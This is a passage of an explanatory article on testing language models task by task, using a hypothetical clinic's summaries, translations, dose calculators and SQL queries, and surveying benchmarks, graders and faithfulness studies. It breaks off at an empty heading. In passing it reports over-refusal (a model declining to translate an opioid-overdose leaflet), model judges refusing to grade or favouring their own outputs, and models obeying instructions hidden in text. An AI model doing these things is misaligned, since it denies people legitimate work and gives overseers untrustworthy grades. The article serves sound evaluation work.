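# Testing language models task by task: accuracy and safety in summarisation, translation, code generation and database queries

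## What does it mean to test a language model for one task and one use?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Since the input can be almost anything, people use one model for jobs that used to need separate software, such as summarising documents, translating, writing computer code and looking up figures in a database. Testing a model means giving it inputs and judging the outputs by some rule. Developers mostly publish results from broad tests of general ability, but someone who wants the model for a particular job needs to know how often it fails at that job and what happens when it does.

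A hypothetical clinic uses one model for four jobs. Doctors have it summarise a patient's record before an appointment. Nurses have it translate discharge instructions for patients who do not read English. A pharmacist has it write a small program that calculates a child's dose from body weight. The manager types questions about the patient database in plain English, and the model turns them into queries in SQL, the standard database language (a task known as text-to-SQL).

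The summary might leave out that another hospital stopped the patient's blood thinner last month, so the doctor assumes the patient still takes it. The translation might turn "one tablet every other day" into "one tablet every day", in otherwise perfect Portuguese. The calculator might read a weight in pounds as kilograms and return more than twice the right dose. When the manager asks how many diabetic patients are overdue for an eye examination, the query might search only patients with an examination on file and miss everyone who has never had one. All four are *silent errors*, meaning wrong outputs that look normal to the person who receives them.

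### Task, use case and failure mode

A *task* is the kind of work someone asks the model to do, such as summarising or translating. A *use case* is a task together with its material, its users and what they do with the output. Summarising clinical notes for a doctor who will review them is the same task as summarising them for the patient to take home, but a different use case.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) contains the nearest established idea, the "scenario", which combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the type of text, when it was written, and who wrote it or whom it is about. One example is answering questions about present-day clinical notes written by doctors in English. That is close to what the clinic needs, but it leaves out who reads the answer and what they do next. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that practical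 use cases involve other factors.

The vocabulary is unsettled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "task" for a single test item with its inputs and success criteria. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency issued with draft guidance in January 2026, asks the public which terms the field should standardise. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule.)

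A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which an output can be wrong or harmful. Summaries have at least two obvious failure modes. An *unsupported statement*, often called a hallucination in the literature, is one that the source text does not back. An *omission* leaves out something important from the source. A summary might lose the same number of points for an invented diagnosis as for a missing allergy, but the two errors need different checks, because a reviewer can look up a suspicious sentence, while an omission leaves no sentence to look up.

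### Accuracy and safety

*Accuracy* is how correct the outputs are by the standard of the task, which differs from one task to another. In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, a practitioner's survey, Yan says a summary should agree with its source and keep the important points, and a translation should preserve meaning and intent. A program has to do what the pharmacist wanted, and a query has to answer the question the manager had in mind.

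*Safety* concerns harm, which can come from a wrong output or a correct one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the existing safety datasets into toxicity, discrimination, privacy and misinformation. Misinformation involves wrong outputs, but privacy harms mostly come from correct ones, as when a receptionist asks for a list of patients with psychiatric diagnoses and the query returns exactly that list. The toxicity group includes instructions for illegal activities, which do more damage the more accurate they are. *Harmful compliance* is carrying out a request that the model should decline under the policy in force. The reverse fault, *over-refusal*, is declining a legitimate request because its content looks dangerous, as when the clinic's model will not translate a leaflet on opioid overdose.

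Wrong outputs also differ in how much harm they can do. A *critical error* is one that could cause serious harm if someone acted on the output. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted something very close to this. They put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models. A radiologist had marked answer options as high-risk if they could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Without reference material, the models averaged 73.5% correct and chose a high-risk option on 12.0% of the questions, so a little under half of their mistakes were high-risk.

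The researchers then supplied material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, in two ways. With passages from a single search, accuracy was 76.0% and the high-risk error rate was 9.6%. With a report compiled by a multi-step search and reasoning system, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the high-risk error rate also rose, to 10.3%. Anyone choosing between the two set-ups on accuracy would therefore have picked the one with more high-risk errors. The researchers also repeated each question to see how stable the answers were. High-risk errors that hardly varied under repetition made up 5.7% of all answers with the single search and 8.0% with the compiled report, so most high-risk errors were stable in both set-ups.

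The difference in high-risk errors is small, and the largest effect in the study improved both measures. When the models received a clinician's written explanation supporting the correct answer, accuracy reached 94.1% and high-risk errors fell to 2.6%. Accuracy and safety are related, but too loosely for the clinic to infer one from the other. High-risk errors were also concentrated in certain questions. On the 15 worst, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models chose a high-risk option when they had no reference material, which an average over 200 questions largely hides.

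### Graders, references and profiles

Every score depends on a *grader*, which decides whether an output is right. The grader can be a person, a formula, a program that runs the output, or another model. Anthropic lists their trade-offs. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive. A *model judge*, a language model used as a grader, can handle free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to calibrate them against human verdicts.

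Many graders compare the output with a *reference*, a correct answer prepared in advance. This works well for an anatomy question whose answer is "homeostasis", but less well for a summary, because two good summaries of the same record may share few sentences.

One test suite can need several graders. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, uses exact match where the answer options are fixed. For database questions, it runs the model's SQL and compares the result with a target, and for free text it uses a jury of three models. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), checks that jury against clinicians on 56 outputs. Agreement was 0.47 between the jury and clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On this small sample, the jury therefore agreed with clinicians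 about as well as another clinician would have, but clinicians did not agree with each other very much.

A *profile* is the set of accuracy and safety results for one model on one task and use case, not averaged into one score. The clinic needs four profiles for its one model. The translation profile might record the rates of dosage errors, omitted warnings and refusals, with a separate limit for each.

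### Five properties on which the tasks differ

The four tasks compare as follows for the clinic. Some entries would differ for other users. For example, a manager who reads SQL can catch errors that the clinic's manager cannot.

| Property | Summarising a record | Translating instructions | Writing a dose calculator | Querying the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the source fix the answer? | Partly: it limits what the summary may state, but not what to select | Largely: it fixes the meaning, but not the wording | Loosely: the request gives the aim and leaves much unstated | Largely, if the question is unambiguous |
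| Are several answers right? | Yes, very many | Yes, many wordings | Yes, many programs | Many queries, usually one correct result |
| Can a machine check the output? | Only in part | Only in part | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Yes, if someone has prepared a correct result |
| Can the user notice an error? | Only by going back to the record | Rarely: the patient reads one of the two languages | If it crashes; rarely if it returns a wrong number | Rarely: the manager sees a plausible figure |
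| Does a machine execute the output? | No | No | Yes | Yes, on real data |

The more fully the source determines the correct output, the more a checker can rely on comparing the two to find errors. A patient's record does not determine which facts a doctor needs today, so a summary can select the wrong facts even when every sentence in it is true. A request for a calculator determines even less. If the request does not mention that weights may be entered in pounds, a program can meet it as written and still be unfit to use.

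When several answers are right, a grader that compares wording with a single reference answer marks down good outputs and can reward bad ones. For example, "every day" and "every other day" differ by one word, so swapping them would hardly change a score based on word overlap.

Automatic checking affects which failures are found before anyone relies on the output. Anthropic describes software as "generally straightforward to evaluate", since a grader can run it and see whether the tests pass. This works for failures that somebody thought to test for, but if every test of the dose calculator enters the weight in kilograms, the tests will miss the fault with pounds.

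How many errors go on to do harm depends on how well the user can notice them. The doctor can check the summary against the record, though this takes time the summary was meant to save. The patient with the Portuguese leaflet cannot check the translation, and neither can the nurse who handed it over, unless she reads Portuguese.

Execution matters because the output takes effect without a person judging it first. A doctor still has to judge a misleading summary before it has any effect, but a bad query can delete or expose records as soon as it runs, and a bad calculator repeats its mistake for every child until someone stops it.

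### From one score per task to HELM

Researchers used to test language software one task at a time, each with its own dataset and customary score. Liang and colleagues describe how testing expanded from single datasets, such as SQuAD for reading comprehension, to small collections such as SuperGLUE and then to large ones such as BIG-bench. An early collection, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), averaged scores across nine tasks and was meant to favour models that share general knowledge of language across tasks. According to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), the best model average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 2019, against 87.1 for briefly trained human annotators. The annotators still clearly beat the best models on six of the nine tasks.

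According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, general benchmarks are meant to track the progress of models over time, not to gauge fitness for any one task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes the resulting mismatch between evaluators, who assess models as general-purpose tools, and users, who typically care about specific jobs. The paper's reason for accepting this mismatch is that capability scores have to be informative about many tasks and still be feasible to produce.

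Off-the-shelf tests may not be very informative. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Yan reports that off-the-shelf tests barely correlate with performance in an application, though this is based on a practitioner's experience, not a measured correlation. Anthropic advises developers to write task-specific tests that mirror the real mix of work.

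HELM, the Stanford project that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, was as broad as the general benchmarks but did not rely on accuracy alone. It ran 30 models under the same conditions on 16 core scenarios and scored them on seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core scenarios.

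The extra metrics revealed problems that accuracy alone did not show. On a set of questions about stories, the third most accurate model's score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the input was changed slightly, for example by adding typing errors. HELM's core set would still have been of limited use to the clinic. It includes only one of the clinic's four tasks, summarising, and the researchers found that automatic scores on two standard news datasets largely failed to separate better summaries from worse ones. They left translation out because they were testing the models as English-only.

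HELM has since split into separate leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) covers seven Arabic benchmarks. An earlier CRFM leaderboard, published in September 2025, tests models on very long inputs and averages scores that are not on the same scale. GPT-4.1 led it with a mean of 0.588, which includes 0.97 on multiple-choice questions about novels and 0.174 on summaries of novels. The summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and every model scored below 0.18 on it.

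The medical offshoot, MedHELM, comes closest to the clinic's needs. It divides medical work into 121 tasks and tests them with 37 benchmarks. The nine models it tested, from 2024 and early 2025, mostly scored highest on writing clinical notes (0.74 to 0.85) and communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89), and consistently struggled with medical calculations, SQL queries and billing codes. The study attributes this to models being better at free text than at structured reasoning. Some of the gap may come from the grading, since a jury of models gives partial credit to a decent note, while a query gets credit only if it returns the right result.

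### What HELM Safety measures

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues extended HELM's approach from general ability to safety. They ran 24 models on five existing benchmarks that span six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 plainly harmful requests, and HarmBench contains 321 more varied ones. AnthropicRedTeam draws on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process, so it tests for over-refusal as well as harmful compliance.

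Two model judges graded everything except BBQ. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, returned a usable verdict for only 72.8% of the responses in the batch with the most grading failures, mainly because it refused to grade harmful text.

HELM Safety averages the five results into one number between 0 and 1, which can hide a low score on a single benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six models, retrieved in November 2025. Their averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. On four of the benchmarks every model scored at least 0.92, but on HarmBench the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. Grok-4 scored the 0.40 and still averaged 0.84. Stanford AIMS's catalogue of AI tests now marks three of the five benchmarks as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched near the top: *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*.

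Kaiyom and colleagues state that their results cannot show that a model is safe, only help to find ways it may be unsafe. The results are also harder for the clinic to use because HELM Safety sorts them by kind of risk, not by task. The clinic can look up how a model responds to requests that involve fraud, but not how it behaves when a document to be translated contains dangerous material, or whether the code it writes would expose patient records, because none of the five benchmarks supplies a patient record, a leaflet or a database. The programmer's question in XSTest counts towards the same score as every other harmless prompt, so the clinic cannot tell from that score whether a model refuses programmers more often than anyone else.

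## When is a summary faithful to its source?

In HELM, automatic scores largely failed to distinguish better summaries from worse ones. One reason is that summaries can have several kinds of flaw, and a check that detects one kind often misses another. Researchers call a summary *faithful* when its source supports every statement in it. This definition doesn't cover omissions, so a faithful summary can still mislead its reader.

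### Five failure modes

Suppose a doctor at the clinic asks the model to summarise this invented news item:

> In a 12-week trial at one hospital, 80 adults with mild asthma took either a new drug or a placebo. Those who took the drug had fewer attacks. Two of them developed a serious rash. Dr Silva, who led the trial, called the result promising. Dr Okafor, who had no part in it, said doctors should wait for a larger trial before prescribing the drug.

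| Failure mode | Faulty summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Patients who took the drug had more attacks." | They had fewer |
| Unsupported addition | "The drug, which costs $40 a month, reduced attacks." | The source gives no price |
| Omission | "Patients on the drug had fewer attacks, and the trial's leader called the result promising." | Both parts are right, but the rash and the advice to wait are missing |
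| Misattribution | "Dr Silva said doctors should wait for a larger trial." | That was Dr Okafor |
| Broadened claim | "The drug prevents attacks in people with asthma." | The trial covered 80 adults with mild asthma for 12 weeks, and they had fewer attacks, not none |

The contradiction is the easiest to confirm because one sentence of the source refutes it. Misattribution is harder to spot because almost every word of the claim appears in the source. The broadened claim looks like ordinary shortening because every summary has to drop details, but it leaves out a detail that limited the original claim.

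Completely invented claims may now be rare, at least in short summaries of scientific papers. For *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark of scientific summarisation, two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of what 50 papers contributed. They judged 91.7% fully supported, about 8% partly supported and none unsupported.

### Claims broader than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden the claims of scientific papers. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals such as *The Lancet*.

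The researchers checked the sentences that reported results for three kinds of broadening. A summary can turn a finding about particular people into a statement about a whole category, as in "the drug prevents attacks". It can also turn a past-tense finding into a present-tense one, or a finding into a recommendation. According to one abstract, the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a general claim about safety.

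Some abstracts already contain broad conclusions, so the researchers measured how much more often the summaries did. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion, compared with 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries, a difference of 69 percentage points. Across different prompts, the difference was 56 to 73 points for Llama 3.3, 45 to 60 for ChatGPT-4o and 26 to 67 for DeepSeek. For Claude models it was between −1 and 20, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

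The models' summaries of the full articles could be compared with human ones, because experts had already summarised the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). When an outcome is common, an odds ratio like this is larger than the ratio of frequencies. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the same odds ratio would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, a little under twice as many.

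Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made things worse, raising the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with a plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its excess falling from 11 points to 4. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee offer only a tentative explanation for the effect of the accuracy prompt, but the effect is a good reason to test such instructions before relying on them.

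The researchers used a strict measure. When one trial found that coffee "did not" cause more irregular heartbeats, they counted a summary's "does not" as broadening the claim. They did not check whether other evidence justified the broader claims. The rates therefore show how often summaries change a claim's scope, and only some of those changes would affect what a doctor does. Peters told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that generalising can seem harmless or even helpful until one notices that the meaning has changed. How much it changes depends partly on the reader. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims differently. All ten models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages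 are a poor guide to current models.

### From matching words to checking claims

The oldest automatic graders compare words. ROUGE, for years the standard score for summaries, measures how much of a reference summary's wording recurs in the output. If the reference is "Patients who took the drug had fewer attacks", the output "Patients who took the drug had more attacks" scores 88% on the simplest version of ROUGE because it repeats seven of the eight words, even though it contradicts the reference. "Attacks were rarer in the treatment group" is correct but scores 25%, because it shares only "attacks" and "the". Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, note that such scores match human judgement less well for the output of large language models, partly because word overlap doesn't measure how a summary selects and organises its content.

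*Entailment models* compare the summary with the source instead of a reference. They are classifiers trained to decide whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. SummaC, from 2022, scored pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combined the scores. This can fail when the support for a sentence is scattered across the source. AlignScore compared larger chunks of text. Training data was scarce because people had to label it, so MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write faulty examples to train on.

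A sentence can contain both a right claim and a wrong one, so in *claim-by-claim checking* the grader splits the summary into small statements and checks each separately. SAFE, one of four such methods that Liu and colleagues used, has a language model split the text into single facts and rewrite each to stand alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. The model then discards facts irrelevant to the request, looks for evidence on each remaining fact, and decides whether the evidence supports it. SAFE normally searches the web for evidence, but the same procedure works with the source text alone.

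Suppose the clinic's model summarises the asthma item like this: "In a 12-week trial, 80 adults with mild asthma took a new drug or a placebo, and those on the drug had fewer attacks. Dr Silva, who led the trial, expects regulators to approve the drug next year."

| Claim in the summary | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Yes |
| 80 adults with mild asthma took part | Yes |
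| They took a new drug or a placebo | Yes |
| Those on the drug had fewer attacks | Yes |
| Dr Silva led the trial | Yes |
| Dr Silva expects approval next year | No |

The *support rate* is five out of six, or 83%. To measure omissions, someone has to list what the summary should contain. The doctor might list four points: the trial was small and short, patients on the drug had fewer attacks, two of them developed a serious rash, and an outside expert advised waiting. The summary contains the first two, so its *coverage rate* is 50%.

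Deleting the second sentence would raise the support rate to 100% and leave coverage at 50%. A model can therefore improve its support rate by writing less, and would score higher on a test that reports only that rate. The support rate also depends on how finely the grader splits the text into claims. If "80 adults" and "mild asthma" counted as two claims, the full summary would score six out of seven, or 86%. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, the full summary fails because one of its claims has no support.

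Coverage gets less attention than support, perhaps because each new document needs a new list and two readers may want different lists. The nearest large-scale evidence is ratings of how informative summaries are. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models released by early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human annotators rated the human summaries as more informative and faithful, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent. When models judged popular-science summaries of research papers, the human summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 for the longest third. A clinic with long patient records therefore has more reason to worry about omissions than a test on short articles would suggest.

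Model judges are the newest of these graders. They can check a whole summary at once or one claim at a time, and they can combine evidence from different parts of the source. They also tend to be biased towards their own output. In Liu and colleagues' study, the five models graded one another's summaries. Including each model's grades for its own summaries reduced the human summaries' lead in faithfulness over all five models, from 0.49 points to 0.26 in the case of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers therefore left self-grading out of their main results.

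### How often the graders are right

Tamber and colleagues ran a range of detectors on four datasets of summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They scored each detector by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries the detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Summaries in it | Best balanced accuracy of an existing detector |
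|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (newest subset) | By specialised models from before ChatGPT | 82.6% |
| RAGTruth (summaries only) | By GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral | 85.1% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Of meetings, by early chat models | 83.4% |
| FaithBench | Of difficult articles, by ten models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.8% |

No single detector led on all four. GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, when judging whole summaries. The best average for claim-by-claim checking was 73.0%, though this method helped some small detectors on FaithBench, where a single bad claim may be hard to find in an otherwise good summary.

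FaithBench consists of 75 articles with ten summaries each. The articles were chosen because existing detectors disagreed on them, so the benchmark is harder than ordinary material. Some of the tested detectors were also used in the selection, which puts those detectors at a disadvantage. Human annotators marked and labelled the faulty passages. Tamber and colleagues used these annotations to build FaithJudge, a model judge that sees human-annotated summaries of the same article before it grades a new one. Given nine annotated summaries, o3-mini scored 84.0% on the tenth, compared with its best FaithBench result of 68.8% without any.

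FaithJudge, which scored 84.0%, missed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had found unfaithful (19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones (13%). It needs people to annotate several summaries of each article first. That is practical for a leaderboard that gives every new model the same articles, but it would not help the clinic's doctor, because nobody has annotated summaries of the next patient's record. Tamber and colleagues have extended FaithJudge to question answering and writing from structured data.

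All of these percentages depend on the human labels being correct, and two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators fail a summary for one unsupported sentence. Most datasets record only one human verdict per summary, so the researchers had five model judges label every sentence. They then compared taking the lowest sentence label, which is the strict rule, with taking the average. On two of the four datasets, the average matched the human verdict better for all five judges, and on the other two it did so for three of the five.

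The researchers also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A detector can therefore agree with such labels more often by being lenient about single errors. That leniency is wrong for the clinic, where one wrong sentence about a blood thinner matters more than nine correct ones.

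Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined cases from two older sets of news summaries where model judges disagreed with the original labels. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other against the label, two human adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one set and 55 of 63 in the other. Across both sets, the adjudicators sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where the models had found an error missing from the label, but in only 27 of the 40 where the label recorded an error and the models had found none.

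Two of the researchers adjudicated, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them. Still, both papers point to errors that people overlook when they label summaries, and the figure of 27 out of 40 means that models overlook some too. Neither paper examined FaithBench, although Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels there as well.

### A leaderboard of unsupported statements

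Vectara maintains the best-known leaderboard comparing models on unsupported statements in summaries. The company sells a detector of such statements and a tool for correcting them, and most of the researchers behind FaithJudge worked there. It grades the leaderboard with its own detector, which it offered to readers at the end of its late 2025 announcement of a new version of the leaderboard. Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that unsupported statements are common, though Tamber and colleagues also published poor results for the open version of its detector.

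The new version has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, because the top models' scores were too close together on the old one. Each model receives an article and an instruction to summarise it in at most a fifth of its length, using only the given text and inferring nothing. The detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as an error. The leaderboard also reports an *answer rate*, the share of articles that the model summarised. Refusals do not count as errors, so without the answer rate a model could look better by declining difficult articles.

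At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest error rate, with the detector flagging 3.3% of its summaries. It flagged 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that is much better at reasoning, and more than 10% each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4. With this many articles, chance explains almost none of the gap between the two Gemini models, and general ability is evidently a poor predictor of these errors.

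Error rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and they generally rose with length. The simple texts include a personal account of panic attacks, and the complex ones include a passage from a processor manual about which pins select the boot mode. The articles cover ten subjects, including medicine, law and sport, and average error rates differed fairly consistently between subjects. The overall rate is therefore not a reliable guide to how often errors would occur in summaries of the clinic's long, technical patient records.

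Differences in length and coverage limit how useful the ranking is to a buyer. Longer summaries contain more claims and so more chances of an error. If 2% of a model's claims lack support and the errors fall at random, a summary with five claims has a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 15 claims has a 26% chance. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which helps, but it does not measure coverage. As Tamber and colleagues point out, a model could avoid unsupported statements altogether by copying out parts of the article.

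The detector is also a source of error. Tamber and colleagues compared the earlier leaderboard's ranking of ten models with one based on FaithBench's human annotations. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order to the human-based ranking, while FaithJudge reversed six. The new version of the leaderboard uses the company's stronger commercial detector, so it may do better, but outsiders cannot easily check because the articles are not public.

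### Is a true addition an error?

Suppose the summary of the asthma trial explains that a placebo contains no active ingredient, which is true but not mentioned in the news item. FaithBench's annotators labelled such additions "benign". They labelled contradictions and unsupported content "unwanted", and unclear cases "questionable". By majority verdict, a benign addition was the most serious fault in 84 of the 750 summaries.

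Researchers have not agreed on how to count summaries with benign additions. FaithBench's original evaluation grouped them with the faithful summaries, while Tamber and colleagues left them out of their accuracy figures. Annotators often disagreed about which additions were benign. When FaithJudge sorted summaries into faithful, benign and unwanted, it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign ones correctly, marking 51 as faithful and 23 as unwanted.

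The argument for counting true additions as errors is that readers assume everything in a summary comes from the source, and cannot tell which sentences do not. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly treat any departure from the original's scope as a fault if the user asked only for a summary, even when the broader claim is true. The late-2025 leaderboard also counts true additions as errors, since its prompt forbids outside knowledge. Some of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and smaller models could therefore come from true additions or sound inferences, which the published rates do not separate from inventions.

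Liu and colleagues argue that summaries should not be judged against the source alone. They think that when a summary goes beyond its source, a human writer is more likely to be explaining it and a model is more likely to be making things up, so a source-only rule penalises people for being helpful. They checked the claims in human and model summaries from five datasets against both the source and the web. Human summaries scored higher under all four checking methods, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

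They then repeated the checks with the source alone. Human summaries still led by about 0.06 on four datasets. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for a general audience, the models led instead, averaging 0.741 against 0.689 for the human summaries. The human score recovered once the checkers could use the web again. This fits the explanation that the writers had added correct background for lay readers.

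Liu and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies found models more factual than people. Their figures support that explanation for only one of the five datasets. On the other four, human writers score higher under either rule, so the older results probably have other causes as well, such as weaker human references. The comparison is also weakened because GPT-5.4 checked the claims in every summary, including its own. The human ratings avoid this problem, and they also favour human writers on faithfulness. When the researchers commissioned 120 new human summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human writers' lead in those ratings grew on all five datasets.

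Checking against the web also works better for some summaries than for others. The web has no information about the clinic's patients. If a record gives an unusual dose and the summary replaces it with the standard one, a search could even support the wrong figure. The clinic would therefore need the source-only rule for a doctor's summary of a record. But a version for patients might have to explain what a placebo is, and a grader applying that rule would mark the explanation as an error.

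## When can a translation be relied on?

Unlike the doctor with a summary, most people who depend on a translation cannot check it against the original. The clinic's patient can judge whether the leaflet is in good Portuguese, but good Portuguese is not evidence that the dose is right, so an error that leaves the text fluent will usually go unnoticed.

### How translations go wrong

These invented examples show what a Portuguese leaflet might mean, put back into English, after each of the main mistakes.

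| Failure mode | English original | What the translation means |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | Do not drink alcohol with these tablets | Drink alcohol with these tablets |
| Wrong number or name | Call Dr Sousa if your temperature goes above 38°C | Call Dr Santos if your temperature goes above 39°C |
| Omission | Take with food. Stop if a rash appears | Take with food |
| Addition | Take one tablet in the morning | Take one tablet in the morning, before eating |
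| Wrong gender or register | Your doctor, Ana Sousa, will call you | The same, but with the masculine word for "doctor" and the "you" for close friends |
| Unrelated output | Keep this leaflet | Thank you for your order |

The harm has little to do with how much text changed. Losing the word "not" reverses a warning, while the wrong form of "you" may only strike the patient as rude. Unrelated output is the one failure in the table that a patient would probably notice without help. (A model can also refuse to translate or obey an instruction hidden in the text, but those are faults in how it handles the content.)

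### BLEU and COMET

For many years the standard automatic score was BLEU, introduced in 2002, which compares the output with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "Take one tablet every other day with food" and the output is "Take one tablet every day with food". (Both would really be in Portuguese.) BLEU calculates what fraction of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. Here the fractions are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4, and their geometric mean is 0.59. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so BLEU multiplies this mean by a penalty of 0.87, giving a score of 0.52 out of 1.

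That output doubles the dose. "Every second day, have one tablet with a meal" is correct, but it scores 0 under the original BLEU formula because it shares no run of three words with the reference. BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where such accidents only partly cancel out. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) notes that scoring against references in a single style fails to reward equally accurate translations with different wording. For two years running, the English-to-German system that people rated best at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, had differed from the one with the best automatic scores. WMT's competitions supply much of the evidence in this field.

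*Learned metrics* such as COMET are designed to compare meaning instead of wording. A language model turns the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content, and another trained component combines these into one score. The developers trained the 2022 version on scores that people had given to translations in earlier WMT competitions, so COMET predicts the score a human rater would give. A related metric, COMETKiwi, does this without a reference. Neither metric explains its score, so a nurse who saw 0.81 beside a translated leaflet would not know whether the dose might be wrong or only the punctuation.

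### Marking errors under MQM

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a human annotator compares the translation with the source, marks each faulty stretch of words (a *span*), and gives it a category and a severity. The categories separate accuracy errors, such as mistranslation, from fluency errors, such as bad grammar. A formula then turns the marks into a score. In the version WMT uses, a minor error generally carries a penalty of 1 point and a major error 5.

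Suppose two models translate "Do not take more than one tablet a day. If you feel dizzy, sit down and call the clinic."

| Translation | Errors marked | Calculation | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clumsy phrase, missing comma, misspelled "clinic", informal "you" (all minor) | 4 × −1 | −4 |
| B | "Not" missing from the first sentence (major) | 1 × −5 | −5 |

Translation B has fewer errors but a worse score, as it should, because it could lead a patient to take an overdose. But the weights are a convention, and two more minor errors would lower A's score to −6, below B's. A clinic would do better to count errors that could harm patients separately than to rely on a weight of 5.

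WMT also uses a quicker scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators still mark errors and their severity, but they skip the categories and set the final score themselves on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

Even experts mark different errors in the same translation. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently annotate the same 600 English–Russian translations. On average, one of the linguists marked 46.8% of the errors that each of the other two had marked, and 65.3% of the severe ones. WMT's own annotators had marked only 12.3% of the errors in the experts' annotations.

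The marking scheme and the time allowed affect rankings of translation systems too. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports one comparison in which WMT's ESA marks separated eight systems into four distinguishable groups. Qualified annotators with enough time separated them into five using ESA, and into eight using a more detailed scheme. Different schemes also produced inconsistent rankings. These differences matter because researchers judge automatic graders by their agreement with human marks.

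### Model judges that mark errors

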